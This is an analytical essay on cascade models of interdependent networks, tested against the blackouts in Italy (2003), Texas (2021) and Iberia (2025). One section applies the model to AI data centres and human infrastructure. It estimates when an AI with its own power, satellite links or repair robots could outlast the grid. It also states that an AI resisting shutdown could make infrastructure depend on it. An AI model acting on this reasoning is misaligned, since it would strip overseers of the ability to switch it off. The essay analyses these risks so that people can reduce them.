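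At 3 a.m. on Sunday 28 September 2003, Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity. This account comes mostly from the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, the association of grid operators in continental Europe. The committee had data from the operators of all five countries involved.

At 03:01 the Lukmanier line, a high-voltage line in Switzerland, sagged too close to a tree. Current jumped to the tree, and the line disconnected. Operators tried to reconnect it, but a protective device blocked them because conditions at the two ends of the line differed too much. Its power shifted to other lines, and the nearby San Bernardino line rose to about 110% of its normal capacity. It could carry that load for roughly 15 minutes before it heated up and sagged too far.

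The Swiss coordinators did not realise how little time they had. Under their checklist for the loss of the Lukmanier line, they should have asked Italy to switch off the pumps that were moving water uphill into reservoirs to generate power later. Those pumps were drawing about 3,500 megawatts, and Italy could have stopped them within about five minutes. Instead, at 03:11, the Swiss phoned Rome and asked Italy to cut imports by 300 megawatts. Italy did so by 03:21, but the cut was too small. At 03:25 the San Bernardino line also hit a tree. The remaining lines into Italy were now badly overloaded, and nearly all of them disconnected within about 12 seconds.

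Italy was short of about 6,600 megawatts. Automatic systems switched off the pumps and many customers, which cut demand by about 10,900 megawatts and would have been more than enough. But the voltage in northern Italy had collapsed as the connection broke, and protection systems were shutting down power plants that had been supplying about 7,500 megawatts. The grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz, kept falling. At 47.5 hertz, protection systems disconnected the remaining plants too, and two and a half minutes after the separation almost the whole country was without power.

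RFE/RL (2003) reported that some 57 million people lost power. Trains stopped in open country, and hospitals had to rely on emergency generators.

The investigators disagreed about blame. UCTE's committee concluded that before the first line failed, the grid had met the basic safety rule that losing any single component must not endanger the rest. Its reason was that the Swiss could count on Italy to stop its pumps. AEEG and CRE, the Italian and French energy regulators, rejected this in their *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003 Culminating in the Separation* (2004) because the Swiss companies had shown no evidence of an agreement about the pumps. SFOE, the Swiss federal energy office, said that Italy had responded too slowly to the phone call. The two grid operators also disagreed about whether the Swiss had mentioned the overloaded line.

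### Getting the power back

Italy's restoration plan relied on 24 hydroelectric and gas turbine units that could perform a black start, which means restarting without power from outside. Some failed or had difficulty starting. Another 31 thermal units had tried to keep running by supplying only their own equipment, but just eight succeeded. Power from France, Switzerland and Slovenia helped operators restore nearly all of the northern grid by 08:00. Several attempts to restart Sicily's grid on its own failed, so it had to wait for power from the mainland. It was fully restored at 21:40, more than 18 hours after the collapse.

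At 06:31 the national control centre in Rome lost all data from the areas around Florence and northern Rome, because part of the telecommunications network that carried its signals had stopped working. At 08:50 it also lost data from Naples and Palermo. UCTE gives no cause for the outage. A plausible explanation is that backup batteries ran out after three hours.

Control room staff got around these problems by phoning crews at the substations, who operated the switches by hand. UCTE says the first loss of data added little to the restoration time, but the later one complicated work in the centre and south. The crews could also carry out the first stages of the restoration plan without any communication. Unlike the model, Italy's grid therefore had people who could take over from a failed control system.

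### How the model's version differs

Buldyrev and colleagues, writing in Nature, present the blackout as a real case of a cascade between networks, in which the shutdown of power stations directly caused Internet nodes to fail. Valdez and colleagues add that failures in communication and transport networks then sped up the failure of the grid. Havlin and colleagues use a map of Italy to show how such a cascade might unfold. In their example, one power station fails and causes four Internet servers to fail. Three more servers lose their connection to the giant component, which causes more power stations to fail, and eventually more than half the system is down.

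The map shows the real locations of the power stations and servers, but the researchers assumed the dependency links between them, connecting each server to its nearest power station. Havlin and colleagues call the picture a "cartoon" of a typical cascade.

| | In the model | In UCTE's inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | A power station in Italy | Two power lines in Switzerland |
| Power failure disables communications | At once, at the nearest server | Control centre lost data links, starting about three hours after the collapse |
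| Communications failure disables power | At once, at every partner station | Not part of the collapse, but hampered the restart |
| Cut off from the main network | Always fails | Usually failed, but one area in the south kept its power |

The middle two rows matter most, because a cascade can go back and forth only if damage returns from the communications network to the grid. In Italy, the collapse took place inside the electricity system. Damage returned from the communications network only afterwards, and it slowed the repairs instead of bringing down more power stations.

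Valdez and colleagues cite Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues (2008), *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models*, for the claim about Italy. Rosato and colleagues simulated faults on the Italian grid and their effect on the country's research Internet. They found that the Internet network in their model could amplify the faults considerably, even when it depended on the grid only moderately. This supports the claim that power failures disable computers, but they did not test whether the computer failures would then bring down more of the grid.

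The last row of the table is also a problem for the model. UCTE compares 2003 with an incident in May 1993, when most of Italy also lost its connection to the rest of Europe and was left about 4,100 megawatts short. Automatic systems disconnected pumps and some customers, the frequency settled at about 48.8 hertz, and the isolated grid kept running. The grid could survive being cut off as long as supply and demand could still be balanced.

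### The objection from physics

The model tracks connections, but current divides between the available paths according to the laws of Ohm and Kirchhoff. When a line fails, its power moves to other paths at once, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. The failures in Switzerland were much closer to this than to the model.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters. They removed up to ten nodes at a time from models of 40 areas of the eastern US grid. For each set of failures, they measured how many generators the remaining nodes could still reach and calculated the size of the blackout from a simplified model of power flows. The correlation between the two measures was only about 0.48, and 0.21 for random failures. Many failures that cut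 fewer than 10% of the connections to generators led to very large blackouts.

The results of the two methods matched in some broad ways. In both, deliberate attacks on important nodes did more damage than random failures. But the results differed on which attacks were worst, and someone deciding where to put fences and guards would want to know that.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, a preprint of a paper published in 2017, went on to test coupled networks. They used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and gave it a communication network with a similar layout. Then they made 5% of the nodes fail at random and varied the share of grid nodes with a link to the communication network. They compared the model of Buldyrev and colleagues with three others that included power flows:

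- In the "ideal" smart grid, the communication nodes have batteries and keep working when the power fails.
- In the "non-ideal" one, communication nodes can fail when their area loses power. If half the local demand goes unmet, the node has a 50% chance of failing.
- In the "vulnerable" one, a communication failure also shuts down the power node it is linked to.

Coupling made the grid safer in the first two and more dangerous in the third. It also made things worse in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, where having no coupling was safest. The difference comes from what the communication network does. In the smart grid models, it carries measurements to a control centre, which can detect an overloaded line and reduce supply or demand before the line fails. The model of Buldyrev and colleagues includes the harm that a communication failure can do but leaves out this protective control,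 which is why the network is built.

These results probably overstate how much a control centre helps, because the model's centre picks the best available response and that response takes effect before the overload spreads. A communication network only helps if whoever receives the information uses it well. In 2003 the phones worked, the operators had a checklist that listed the right response, and the line was overloaded for 24 minutes, yet they asked for a cut less than a tenth as large as the one available.

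The third smart grid model includes power flows, yet coupling still makes the grid more fragile, so physics explains only part of the disagreement. It differs from the other two in assuming that a power station shuts down as soon as it loses its control signal. Korkali and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since engineers try to design grids to prevent it. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, take an intermediate position. They agree that a model needs power flows, but find that cascades can still occur when the grid and its communication network depend on each other. They also propose a way of redistributing power during a cascade that limits the damage in many cases.

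### How the modellers reply

Valdez and colleagues concede that the original model "cannot be directly applied" to a power grid and its control system, which they say the 2010 paper mentioned only as an illustration. A grid doesn't need to be in one piece to work, and operators sometimes split it up on purpose to stop a cascade. According to Valdez and colleagues, such models are meant to show what kinds of behaviour are possible, while predictions about a particular system need much more engineering detail.

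They do not think the physics makes the model irrelevant, however. If line A fails because the failure of line B overloaded it, A in effect depended on B. An overload can therefore act like a dependency link, even between distant lines. The comparison isn't exact, because the order in which lines fail affects the result of an overload but makes no difference in the original model.

They also accept the findings of Korkali and colleagues and argue that these fit their theory. In their view, coupled networks are fragile because a node cannot work without its partner. If losing the control system never shuts down a power station, adding a control system can only help. They maintain that control failures have often played a crucial part in real blackouts. The August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, in which monitoring software failed, is better evidence for this than Italy's.

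Valdez and colleagues describe a later version of the model in which small detached clusters can survive if they contain enough nodes. When the required size is small, the collapse tends to become gradual. The sudden drop therefore depends on both the dependency links and the original rule that detached parts fail.

In another version, the two networks are square grids, and each node depends on a partner within a set distance. As random damage increases, the networks break down gradually if that distance is less than about eight grid steps and collapse suddenly if it is greater. On the map of Italy, each server depends on the nearest power station, so these links may be too short for a sudden collapse. But sudden collapses can also happen with very short dependency links if the links within each network are long.

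Under some conditions, the square grids are also vulnerable in a way that random networks are not: destroying everything within a certain radius of one point starts a cascade that spreads across the whole system. The radius needed does not grow with the size of the system, so a large country would be no safer than a small one from a single earthquake or attack of that size.

In most of these later models, every node still has exactly one partner and only the giant component works. Valdez and colleagues say that a lack of data on real coupled networks is holding back more realistic models. To apply the model to an actual grid, someone would have to find out which power stations stop when their computers fail, how long their batteries last, and whether staff can run them by hand.

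## The same mathematics applied to AI computing and human infrastructure

The original model paired power stations with control computers, but its equations work for any two networks, such as AI computing and the human-run infrastructure that supports it. The model that follows is only an illustration. It assumes random networks and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, since nobody knows the real values.

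In this model, H is the human-run infrastructure and A is the AI computing. H's nodes could be substations, water pumps and telephone exchanges, and A's nodes could be data centres. Nodes in both networks have four links on average. Each A node needs one randomly chosen H node and fails if that H node fails. As before, only the giant component of each network counts as working, and p is the share of H that survives the initial damage.

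### Which network fails first

If nothing in H needs AI, the dependence is one-sided and H behaves like a single network. Its working share h follows

h = p(1 − e^(−4h)),

and it keeps a giant component until p falls to 0.25. The AI nodes that still have a working supplier are a random share h of A, so the AI's working share a follows the same equation with h in place of p:

a = h(1 − e^(−4a)).

The AI therefore collapses when h falls to 0.25. Substituting this value into the first equation gives p = 0.25/(1 − e^(−1)), or about 0.40, so the AI collapses once about 60% of H has failed. H itself does not collapse until 75% of it has failed.

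With full mutual dependence, each H node also needs the AI node it supplies. This is the model of Buldyrev and colleagues. Both networks collapse together at p ≈ 0.61, after 39% of H has failed.

| Share of H that fails at the start | H still working (one-sided) | AI still working (one-sided) | Each still working (mutual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 72% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 59% | 56% |
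| 40% | 53% | 43% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

Under one-sided dependence, the AI always does worse than H, because it loses some nodes when their suppliers fail and more when its own network breaks up. This fits Heninger's claim that an AI can't safely destroy the infrastructure it runs on. But this dependence wouldn't protect people much. After 30% damage, the two networks are in nearly the same state, and by the time the AI collapses, three-quarters of the infrastructure that people use has stopped working.

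The AI's earlier collapse also depends on the model's doubtful rule that a data centre has failed if it loses contact with the main AI network, even though it could carry on computing alone. If AI nodes don't need each other, a equals h, and some of the AI keeps running until H collapses. Byrnes's AI, which fits on a single chip, would be an extreme example.

Mutual dependence is much worse for people, because 40% damage is then enough to destroy H completely.

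### The cost of switching the AI off

People might also shut the AI down on purpose. Let c be the share of H's nodes that stop working without AI. Switching off all AI disables those nodes, and others fail because they lose their connection to H's giant component. If the affected nodes are spread at random, H's working share S follows

S = (1 − c)(1 − e^(−4S)).

This is the equation for random damage with 1 − c in place of p, so a switch-off damages H as much as the random failure of a share c of its nodes. If c is zero, H stays at 98%, since about 2% of the nodes in a random network like this are already outside the giant component. H falls to 65% if c is 30% and to 26% if c is 60%, and it collapses completely once c reaches 75%. For other values of k, the threshold is c = 1 − 1/k.

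The damage from the switch-off also grows faster as c rises. Each extra percentage point of c lowers H's working share by a little over one point when c is close to zero, and by about two points near the threshold. Even a c of 10% could be serious, because H would fall to 87%, which might mean that one in ten towns had no water.

People would do better to switch the AI off before an emergency than during one, because H collapses more easily when part of it has already failed. If 30% of H has failed for some other reason, the level of c above which H collapses drops from 75% to about 64%.

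The layout of H also matters. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) gives a percolation threshold of 0.593 for a square grid, in which each node links only to its four nearest neighbours. If H were laid out like that, it would collapse once c reached about 41%, even with as many links per node as the random network. The random network tolerates a much higher c because it has long-distance links.

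### Infrastructure that partly depends on AI

Probably only some parts of H need AI. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) analyses cascading failure when only a share of each network depends on the other. In the version that fits here, every AI node still needs H, a share c of H's nodes need AI, and the damage starts in H.

If c is below about 21%, the AI shrinks gradually to nothing as the damage increases. If c is higher, the AI collapses suddenly at some point. According to Parshani and colleagues, this boundary is the same for any two networks with equal numbers of links, as long as there are enough of them. Solving their equations for four links per node gives these results:

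| Share of H that needs AI (c) | Damage to H when the AI collapses | AI working just before | H working just before | H working just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 30% | 51% | 7% | 22% | 16% |
| 50% | 46% | 17% | 26% | 4% |
| 100% | 39% | 31% | 31% | 0% |

As c increases, it takes less damage to bring down the AI, and the AI's collapse does more harm to H. Some of H survives if c is below about 54%, but above that the two networks disappear together. This limit is lower than the 75% for a deliberate switch-off because H is already badly damaged when the AI collapses.

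The safe region below 21% may not exist for networks laid out on a map. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* finds that two square grids can collapse suddenly however weakly they are coupled. It assumes that a node's partner could be anywhere on the other grid. That assumption could be more realistic for AI than for a power station and its local control computer, because a town's pumping station might depend on a data centre in another country.

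*Multilayer network science* (2025), a review of the field, reports that experimenters have produced the sudden transition in coupled layers of superconducting material. This is good evidence for the mathematics, but infrastructure may behave differently because it has operators who could switch to manual control.

### An AI with its own power supply

Parshani and colleagues' model also covers AI nodes that can run without H. If H doesn't need AI and 10% of the AI's nodes have their own supply, the AI collapses after 66% of H has failed, up from 60%. With 20% self-supplied, it collapses after 72% of H has failed. With more than 25%, part of the AI survives even if all of H fails. With half, about 40% of the AI keeps working.

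This is the switch-off calculation in reverse. With four links per node, some of H can survive the loss of all AI if less than 75% of H needs AI, and some AI computing can survive the loss of all of H if more than 25% of AI nodes can supply themselves. If c were above 75% and more than 25% of AI nodes could supply themselves, some AI computing could survive the loss of H, but people could no longer switch off the AI without destroying H.

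On-site power plants are becoming common at data centres. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) write in *US Grid Constraints* that the grid still serves most data centres in the United States, but they expect on-site plants to power well over half of the new ones from 2028. The research firm Cleanview found about 60 planned data centres with a combined 97 gigawatts of their own generation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*.

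Few of these sites would count as self-supplied in the model. H includes gas networks as well as grids, so a site with a gas plant still needs an H node. Sites with solar panels and batteries come closer to being self-supplied.

A site can also have backup communications. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes*, study nodes that keep themselves and any nodes still connected to them working after losing contact with the giant component. One example is an Internet hub that switches to satellites after its fibre links fail.

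Yuan and colleagues find that reinforcing a random 17.6% of the nodes in each of two fully dependent networks is enough to prevent a sudden collapse. That figure holds for random networks with any average number of links. In the worked model, this reinforcement would leave 44% of each network working after 40% of the nodes failed, instead of none. After 60% failed, only about 3% of each network would remain. Protecting more networks takes more reinforcement. For three networks that all depend on each other, the researchers' formula gives about 35%.

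Reinforcing a node doesn't protect it from the failure of a node it depends on. A data centre with a satellite link still fails if the H node that powers it fails. An AI that wanted to survive the loss of H would first need its own power supply, and could then use satellite links to keep its remaining sites connected.

### Repairs that need another network

In the models so far, a failed node stays failed. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (2015) adds repair crews, who work at the edge of the part that still functions because they can bring in equipment through it. As Valdez and colleagues describe the model, crews can restore a failed pair only if both of its nodes are next to their own network's giant component. Each such pair is repaired with some probability, and the whole system recovers if that probability is above a critical value.

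Valdez and colleagues also suggest that a small repair effort during the long plateau before a collapse might prevent it. Repair crews could use that time if they noticed that a collapse was developing.

Robots could do some of this work for AI. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* (September 2026) reports that Meta was still testing robots for tasks such as turning equipment off and on and connecting network cables. In the model, those robots repair only A's nodes. If a data centre is down because its substation has burned out, they can't bring it back until somebody repairs the substation. Robots that repaired power lines would change the result much more.

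*Recovery coupling in multilayer networks* (Danziger and Barabási, 2022) argues that infrastructures depend on each other most clearly during repair. It reports little evidence for Buldyrev and colleagues' assumption that communication failures bring down power grids, but plenty of evidence that damage to one network slows repairs to another. After Hurricane Sandy, for example, flooded roads delayed power repairs, and some of those roads could not drain because their pumps had no electricity.

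To test this, they recorded more than five million power outages in the United States during 2019. For most utilities, the number of repairs was proportional to the number of outages 95% of the time, but in large disasters repairs fell behind. A general shortage of crews doesn't explain the delay after Tropical Storm Imelda, which flooded parts of Texas that September, because outages far from the floods took no longer to repair than on ordinary days. Within ten hours, crews had repaired more than 95% of the outages over 30 kilometres from a flooded road, while 40% of those within 5 kilometres of one were still unrepaired.

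Danziger and Barabási's model treats the number of failures as a balance between damage and repair. If crews repair a failed node R times as fast as a working one fails, the share of nodes out of service settles at 1/(1 + R). They then let the repair rate in each network fall when the other network is damaged. The networks still recover from small disturbances, but after a large enough one neither can recover, because each needs the other for its repairs, which they call a "catch 22". If repairs depend entirely on the other network and there are four links per node, neither network can recover once three-quarters of their nodes have failed, however quickly crews could work in normal times.

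This could make a switch-off damaging even if c is zero. Suppose R is 20, so about 5% of H's nodes are out of service at any time. No node needs AI to run, but repair crews use it to find faults, order parts and plan their routes. If crews worked at a tenth of their normal speed without AI, R would fall to 2, and a third of H's nodes would eventually be out of service. That is about as bad as a c of 33%, except that the failures would build up gradually. People would have time to find other ways of organising the work, and might find them long before a third of the nodes had failed.

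An AI with repair robots faces the same problem, because the robots need computing power to control them, electricity to charge them and a way to reach the damage. The AI might keep a partly damaged network running for years, yet be unable to restart it after a complete shutdown. A few sites with their own power and robots would therefore be far more useful to it than a larger number of robots that all stopped working when the grid failed.

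### What a map of real dependencies changes

The worked model gives each AI node exactly one supplier. In *SPARC*, Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) mapped actual dependencies between Europe's high-voltage grid and 552 buildings that house Internet exchanges, where networks pass traffic to each other. Like AI data centres, these buildings draw power from nearby substations and keep backup generators.

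Grid operators don't publish which substation feeds which building, so Shreedhar and colleagues assigned most buildings three nearby candidates and counted a building as losing power only if all of them failed. If substations fail at random, about 79% of these candidates must fail before half of the exchange sites (each being one exchange in one building) lose power. This follows almost directly from having three suppliers, because 0.79³ is about a half. Giving each AI node three suppliers in the worked model would delay collapse from 60% damage to about 70%.

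Deliberate attacks do far more harm than random failures. If the substations shared by the most buildings fail first, losing 16% of the substations cuts power to half of the exchange sites. The worked model includes only random failures, so it could greatly underestimate the damage from an AI or a person who had studied the map. It could also underestimate the damage from a switch-off. If the largest control centres adopted AI first, the nodes that failed would be among the most important in H, and a fairly small c might do as much damage as a large one does in the model.

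Detached parts of a grid can also survive, as Italy's grid did in 1993, and allowing for this changes the results greatly. Shreedhar and colleagues simulate the loss of the most central 5% of substations. Hardly any exchange sites depend directly on those substations, but losing them breaks the grid into hundreds of islands. If only the largest island keeps its power, 52% of the exchange sites go dark. If islands with enough power plants of their own also survive, between 9% and 15% do. The worked model uses the first, more pessimistic rule. When the continental grid split into three in 2006, all three parts kept their power after disconnecting some customers.

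The equations also count rounds of failure without specifying how long a round lasts. In Shreedhar and colleagues' simulation, if every building has the 12 hours of fuel that the industry standard requires, the loss of 52% of sites doesn't happen until the twelfth hour. The 2006 split lasted less than two hours, so it would have taken none of them offline. Fuel reserves like these could also change which network fails first.

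Nodes can also fail partially. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) uses a model in which a node can run at reduced capacity. A hospital that loses its AI software might stay open but see fewer patients, and c can't represent this partial loss.

The biggest gap is the value of c. In *Resilience Enhancement of Electricity-Computing Interdependency System against Contingency*, Zheng and Yang (2026) note that researchers have not assessed how a shortage of computing would affect essential services. Their model of a city includes hospitals, banks and water systems that need both electricity and computing, but they assume the strength of each dependency. They find that if the city has only 30% of its normal power, giving the data centre top priority leaves every other service with none. At 60%, the same priority helps, because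 the other services get enough electricity to use the computing. This suggests that the harm from switching AI off may depend on what else has failed. But their figures cover all computing, and a city could lose its AI while its ordinary databases kept running. Cloud outages give some evidence about the wider dependence on computing.

Nobody in the worked model plans ahead, but an AI that wanted to avoid being switched off would have a reason to increase c. The easiest way might be to do useful work reliably until people stopped maintaining the alternatives. Companies competing to cut costs could increase c in the same way without any misaligned AI. People can reduce c by keeping manual controls and staff who know how to use them, which would cost money every year, even when the AI was working perfectly.

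## Texas in 2021 and Iberia in 2025: who is harmed first when a grid fails

The network models measure time in rounds of failure, but a person on an oxygen machine and a data centre on diesel can each last only hours without the grid. Two recent grid failures show how long each has. In February 2021, Texas came within minutes of losing its whole grid in a freeze, and millions of people went without power for days. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost their grids in about half a minute and had them back by the next morning.

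### How gas and electricity failed together in Texas

The most detailed account of the Texas failure is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. Temperatures fell to about −14°C in Austin and −12°C in Houston. Gas wells froze, and gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana dropped to less than half its January level. Across Texas and its neighbours, 1,045 generating units failed or lost output, more than half of them gas-fired. Freezing equipment caused 44% of these failures and fuel problems 31%. Most of the units that froze did so at temperatures their owners had said they could withstand.

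ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, could import little power because its links to other grids can carry only about 1,220 megawatts. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts of its generation was unavailable, nearly half its record winter demand.

The Texas grid came closest to collapse early on 15 February. As power plants failed, ERCOT's control room ordered local grid companies to cut off customers, starting with 1,000 megawatts of demand at 1:20 a.m. A grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and in the United States it should stay very close to 60 hertz. As more plants failed, the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz at 1:51, which started a nine-minute timer on protective equipment at power plants. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected, which could have blacked out the whole grid.

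Texas also has equipment that cuts off customers automatically when the frequency falls to 59.3 hertz. But the frequency bottomed out at 59.304, so only a small part of that equipment operated while the timer at the power plants was running. By 2:00 a.m. the control room had ordered the grid companies to cut 10,500 megawatts of demand, and these orders had brought the frequency back above 59.4 hertz after four minutes and 23 seconds.

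The cuts saved the grid but made the gas shortage worse. Most of the gas facilities the investigators surveyed were not on the lists of critical customers, so some lost power when the grid companies cut off their areas. They then supplied less gas to power plants that were already short of it. Because damage passed from electricity to gas and back again, this mutual dependence resembles the model of Buldyrev and colleagues more closely than Italy's 2003 blackout does. FERC and NERC could not work out how much gas was lost this way, since ice and storm damage were cutting off gas facilities at the same time.

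The power cuts were supposed to rotate so that each area lost electricity only briefly. But by the evening of 15 February, ERCOT, the grid operator, needed to keep 20,000 megawatts switched off. Grid companies were trying to spare hospitals and police stations, and had to leave at least a quarter of demand connected for automatic equipment to cut in an emergency. That left few other areas to cut, so they struggled to rotate the outages. A University of Houston survey, reported by The Texas Tribune (2021), found that almost 70% of people on the main grid lost power, for 42 hours on average.

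Sources differ on how many people were affected. FERC and NERC say that more than 4.5 million people lost power, while the trade publication DCD gives 4.5 million homes and businesses. DCD's figure fits the survey better, because 70% of the roughly 26 million people ERCOT serves would be about 18 million.

Texas has since passed a law requiring power plants and important gas facilities to prepare for extreme weather, and ordered officials to map the gas facilities that power plants need. According to The Texas Tribune, the state has added many solar farms and batteries, but expects AI data centres to increase demand steeply.

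### Two ways of counting the dead

The state health department's final count was 246 deaths between 11 February and 4 June (The Texas Tribune, 2022), including some people who died later of injuries from the storm and some whose bodies were found during repairs. Insurance Journal (2022) gives the causes. Cold killed 161 people, most aged 60 or over. Another 25 died because an existing illness got worse, for example after their oxygen or dialysis was interrupted. Carbon monoxide killed 19, and the rest died mainly in road accidents, fires and falls.

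BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated a much higher toll by comparing the number of deaths each week, excluding those from Covid-19, with the number expected from 2015 to 2019 data. In the week ending 20 February, Texas had 702 more deaths than expected, with a range of 426 to 978. Deaths from heart and circulatory disease rose sharply, which might explain much of the gap, since an official who sees a heart attack on a death certificate may not know that the house was freezing.

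Some of those people might have died from the cold even if the power had stayed on, but BuzzFeed News found no similar rise in neighbouring states that had the same storm without such widespread outages. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compares 1,174 nursing homes within Texas. Of these, 231 reported losing power or water, and the study associates those losses with a death rate 0.13 percentage points higher.

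Water service failed along with electricity. Pipes burst, pumps stopped, and more than 14 million people had to boil their water. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

### How Texas data centres kept running

Most data centres did much better. Every operator interviewed for DCD's *How data centers survived the Texas storm* (2021) had enough diesel on site for at least 48 hours, slightly longer than the average household outage. Some of Digital Realty's Houston sites lost grid power for 10 to 14 hours at a time and some of its Dallas sites for 6 to 12 hours, while other sites never lost it. One Netrality building in Houston had enough diesel for 7 to 10 days.

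Getting more fuel was the weak point. Texan suppliers had no electricity to pump diesel into their trucks, so the diesel had to come from other states, partly over closed or icy roads. Some trucks drove at about five miles an hour. Digital Realty's supplier barely met its promise to deliver within 24 hours. An Equinix site in Dallas stayed online, but two people at other companies told DCD they had heard it was close to running out of fuel, and one of them put the remaining supply at eight hours.

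A few data centres failed, including the health-care company Availity's, which was down for 11 hours, and the City of Austin's, according to DCD. The sites that kept running needed people who were prepared to stay. TRG Datacenters' *100% Uptime During Storm Uri* describes a Houston crew who remained on site while the generators ran from 14 to 19 February.

Diesel would be a much bigger problem for a large AI data centre. A generator gets roughly 14 kilowatt-hours from a US gallon, so Netrality's 65,000 gallons would produce about 900 megawatt-hours, enough to run a site drawing four or five megawatts for 7 to 10 days. A 100-megawatt AI data centre would burn the same fuel in nine hours. At full power it would need around 170,000 gallons a day, or about 20 large road tankers. An AI that only had to keep a finished model running might make the fuel last longer by switching off most of the chips.

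People's decisions also influenced what failed first. The Texas Advanced Computing Center, which has a supercomputer but no diesel generators, kept its grid power because it counted as critical infrastructure. Its staff knew that nearby homes were dark, so they cut its consumption from about six megawatts to less than one. FiberTown's data centre in Bryan also stayed on the grid, partly because it housed an emergency call centre, whose workers slept in the building while they organised rescues of people trapped in cold homes. Another FiberTown customer, an energy company, relied on the site to help deliver natural gas. Some of the people and power plants in trouble therefore depended on the data centre.

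Governments can also make data centres give up grid power. During a storm in January 2026, the US energy secretary authorised several grid operators to tell data centres and other large users to run on their own generators, according to Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026). He said such generators could supply 35 gigawatts nationally. This leaves more electricity for homes, but only until the generators run out of diesel.

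### Half a minute in Spain and Portugal

The Iberian grid failed because its voltage was too high. Voltage tends to rise when power lines are lightly loaded. Power plants and large coils called shunt reactors can hold it down by absorbing reactive power.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official inquiry by Europe's association of grid operators, describes several weaknesses in Spain's power system. Many wind and solar plants could not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, and this higher limit left little room before plants disconnected to protect themselves.

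Power flows had also been swinging back and forth during the half hour before the collapse. The Spanish and French operators stopped the swings, but their measures raised the voltage. Staff had disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low and had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The rest of the collapse was too fast for anyone to stop:

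- **12:32:57:** A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it.
- **12:33:16:** Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected, removing another 727 megawatts.
- **12:33:17:** Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, removing 928 megawatts.
- **12:33:19:** The frequency was falling, and the peninsula lost step with the rest of Europe.
- **12:33:21:** The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.
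- **12:33:24:** The system collapsed, according to a preliminary chronology from ENTSO-E (2025).

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Common-mode failure contributed to this cascade, because many plants shared the same kind of control and had badly chosen protection settings. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the technical rules. According to a section of the final report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. Under Europe's system for classifying incidents, a voltage violation counts only if it lasts more than 30 seconds.

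Automatic equipment started disconnecting customers, as operators in Texas had done by hand, but this could not save the grid. Disconnecting customers worked in Texas because the problem there was too little electricity. In Spain the main problem was voltage, and cutting demand raises voltage because it leaves power lines more lightly loaded.

### Starting again from nothing

Spain lost all 25,638 megawatts of its demand and Portugal all 5,900, according to Digital Substation. Unlike Texas, they needed a black start, which means restarting the grid from a total shutdown. To help Spain restart, operators re-energised a line from France after 11 minutes and the link to Morocco after 31. Meanwhile, hydroelectric plants inside Spain started without outside power, and operators gradually connected them to more of the grid.

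Restoration was harder in Portugal, where the two plants able to perform a black start both failed at first. One succeeded at 16:11, more than three and a half hours after the collapse, and the other at 17:26. A line from Spain came back at 18:36 and sped up the restoration. ENTSO-E reports that Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00.

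These restarts took skilled people in several countries, even with the rest of Europe's grid working normally and few power plants physically damaged. A total blackout in Texas would probably have lasted much longer, because many of its plants were frozen or short of gas and it could import very little power. Digital Substation reports that the experts who investigated the Iberian blackout want black-start plants tested every three years and after significant changes to their controls.

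### What stopped in Iberia, and who died

Trains stopped, 35,000 passengers had to be evacuated, and Lisbon and Porto suspended their metros. Power Technology reports that hospitals in Madrid and Catalonia used generators for critical patients and paused routine work.

*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (2025), by García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, estimates that Spain had 147 more deaths than expected over three days, but the uncertainty range runs from 35 fewer to 330 more, so this could be chance. The increase was clearer among people aged 65 to 84, who had 94 extra deaths. On the day of the blackout, deaths were slightly below the expected number. García-García and colleagues cite media reports of ten deaths directly related to the blackout, but say their method cannot show what caused the increase. The blackout also interrupted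 the computer system that Spain uses to count deaths, and reports arrived several days late.

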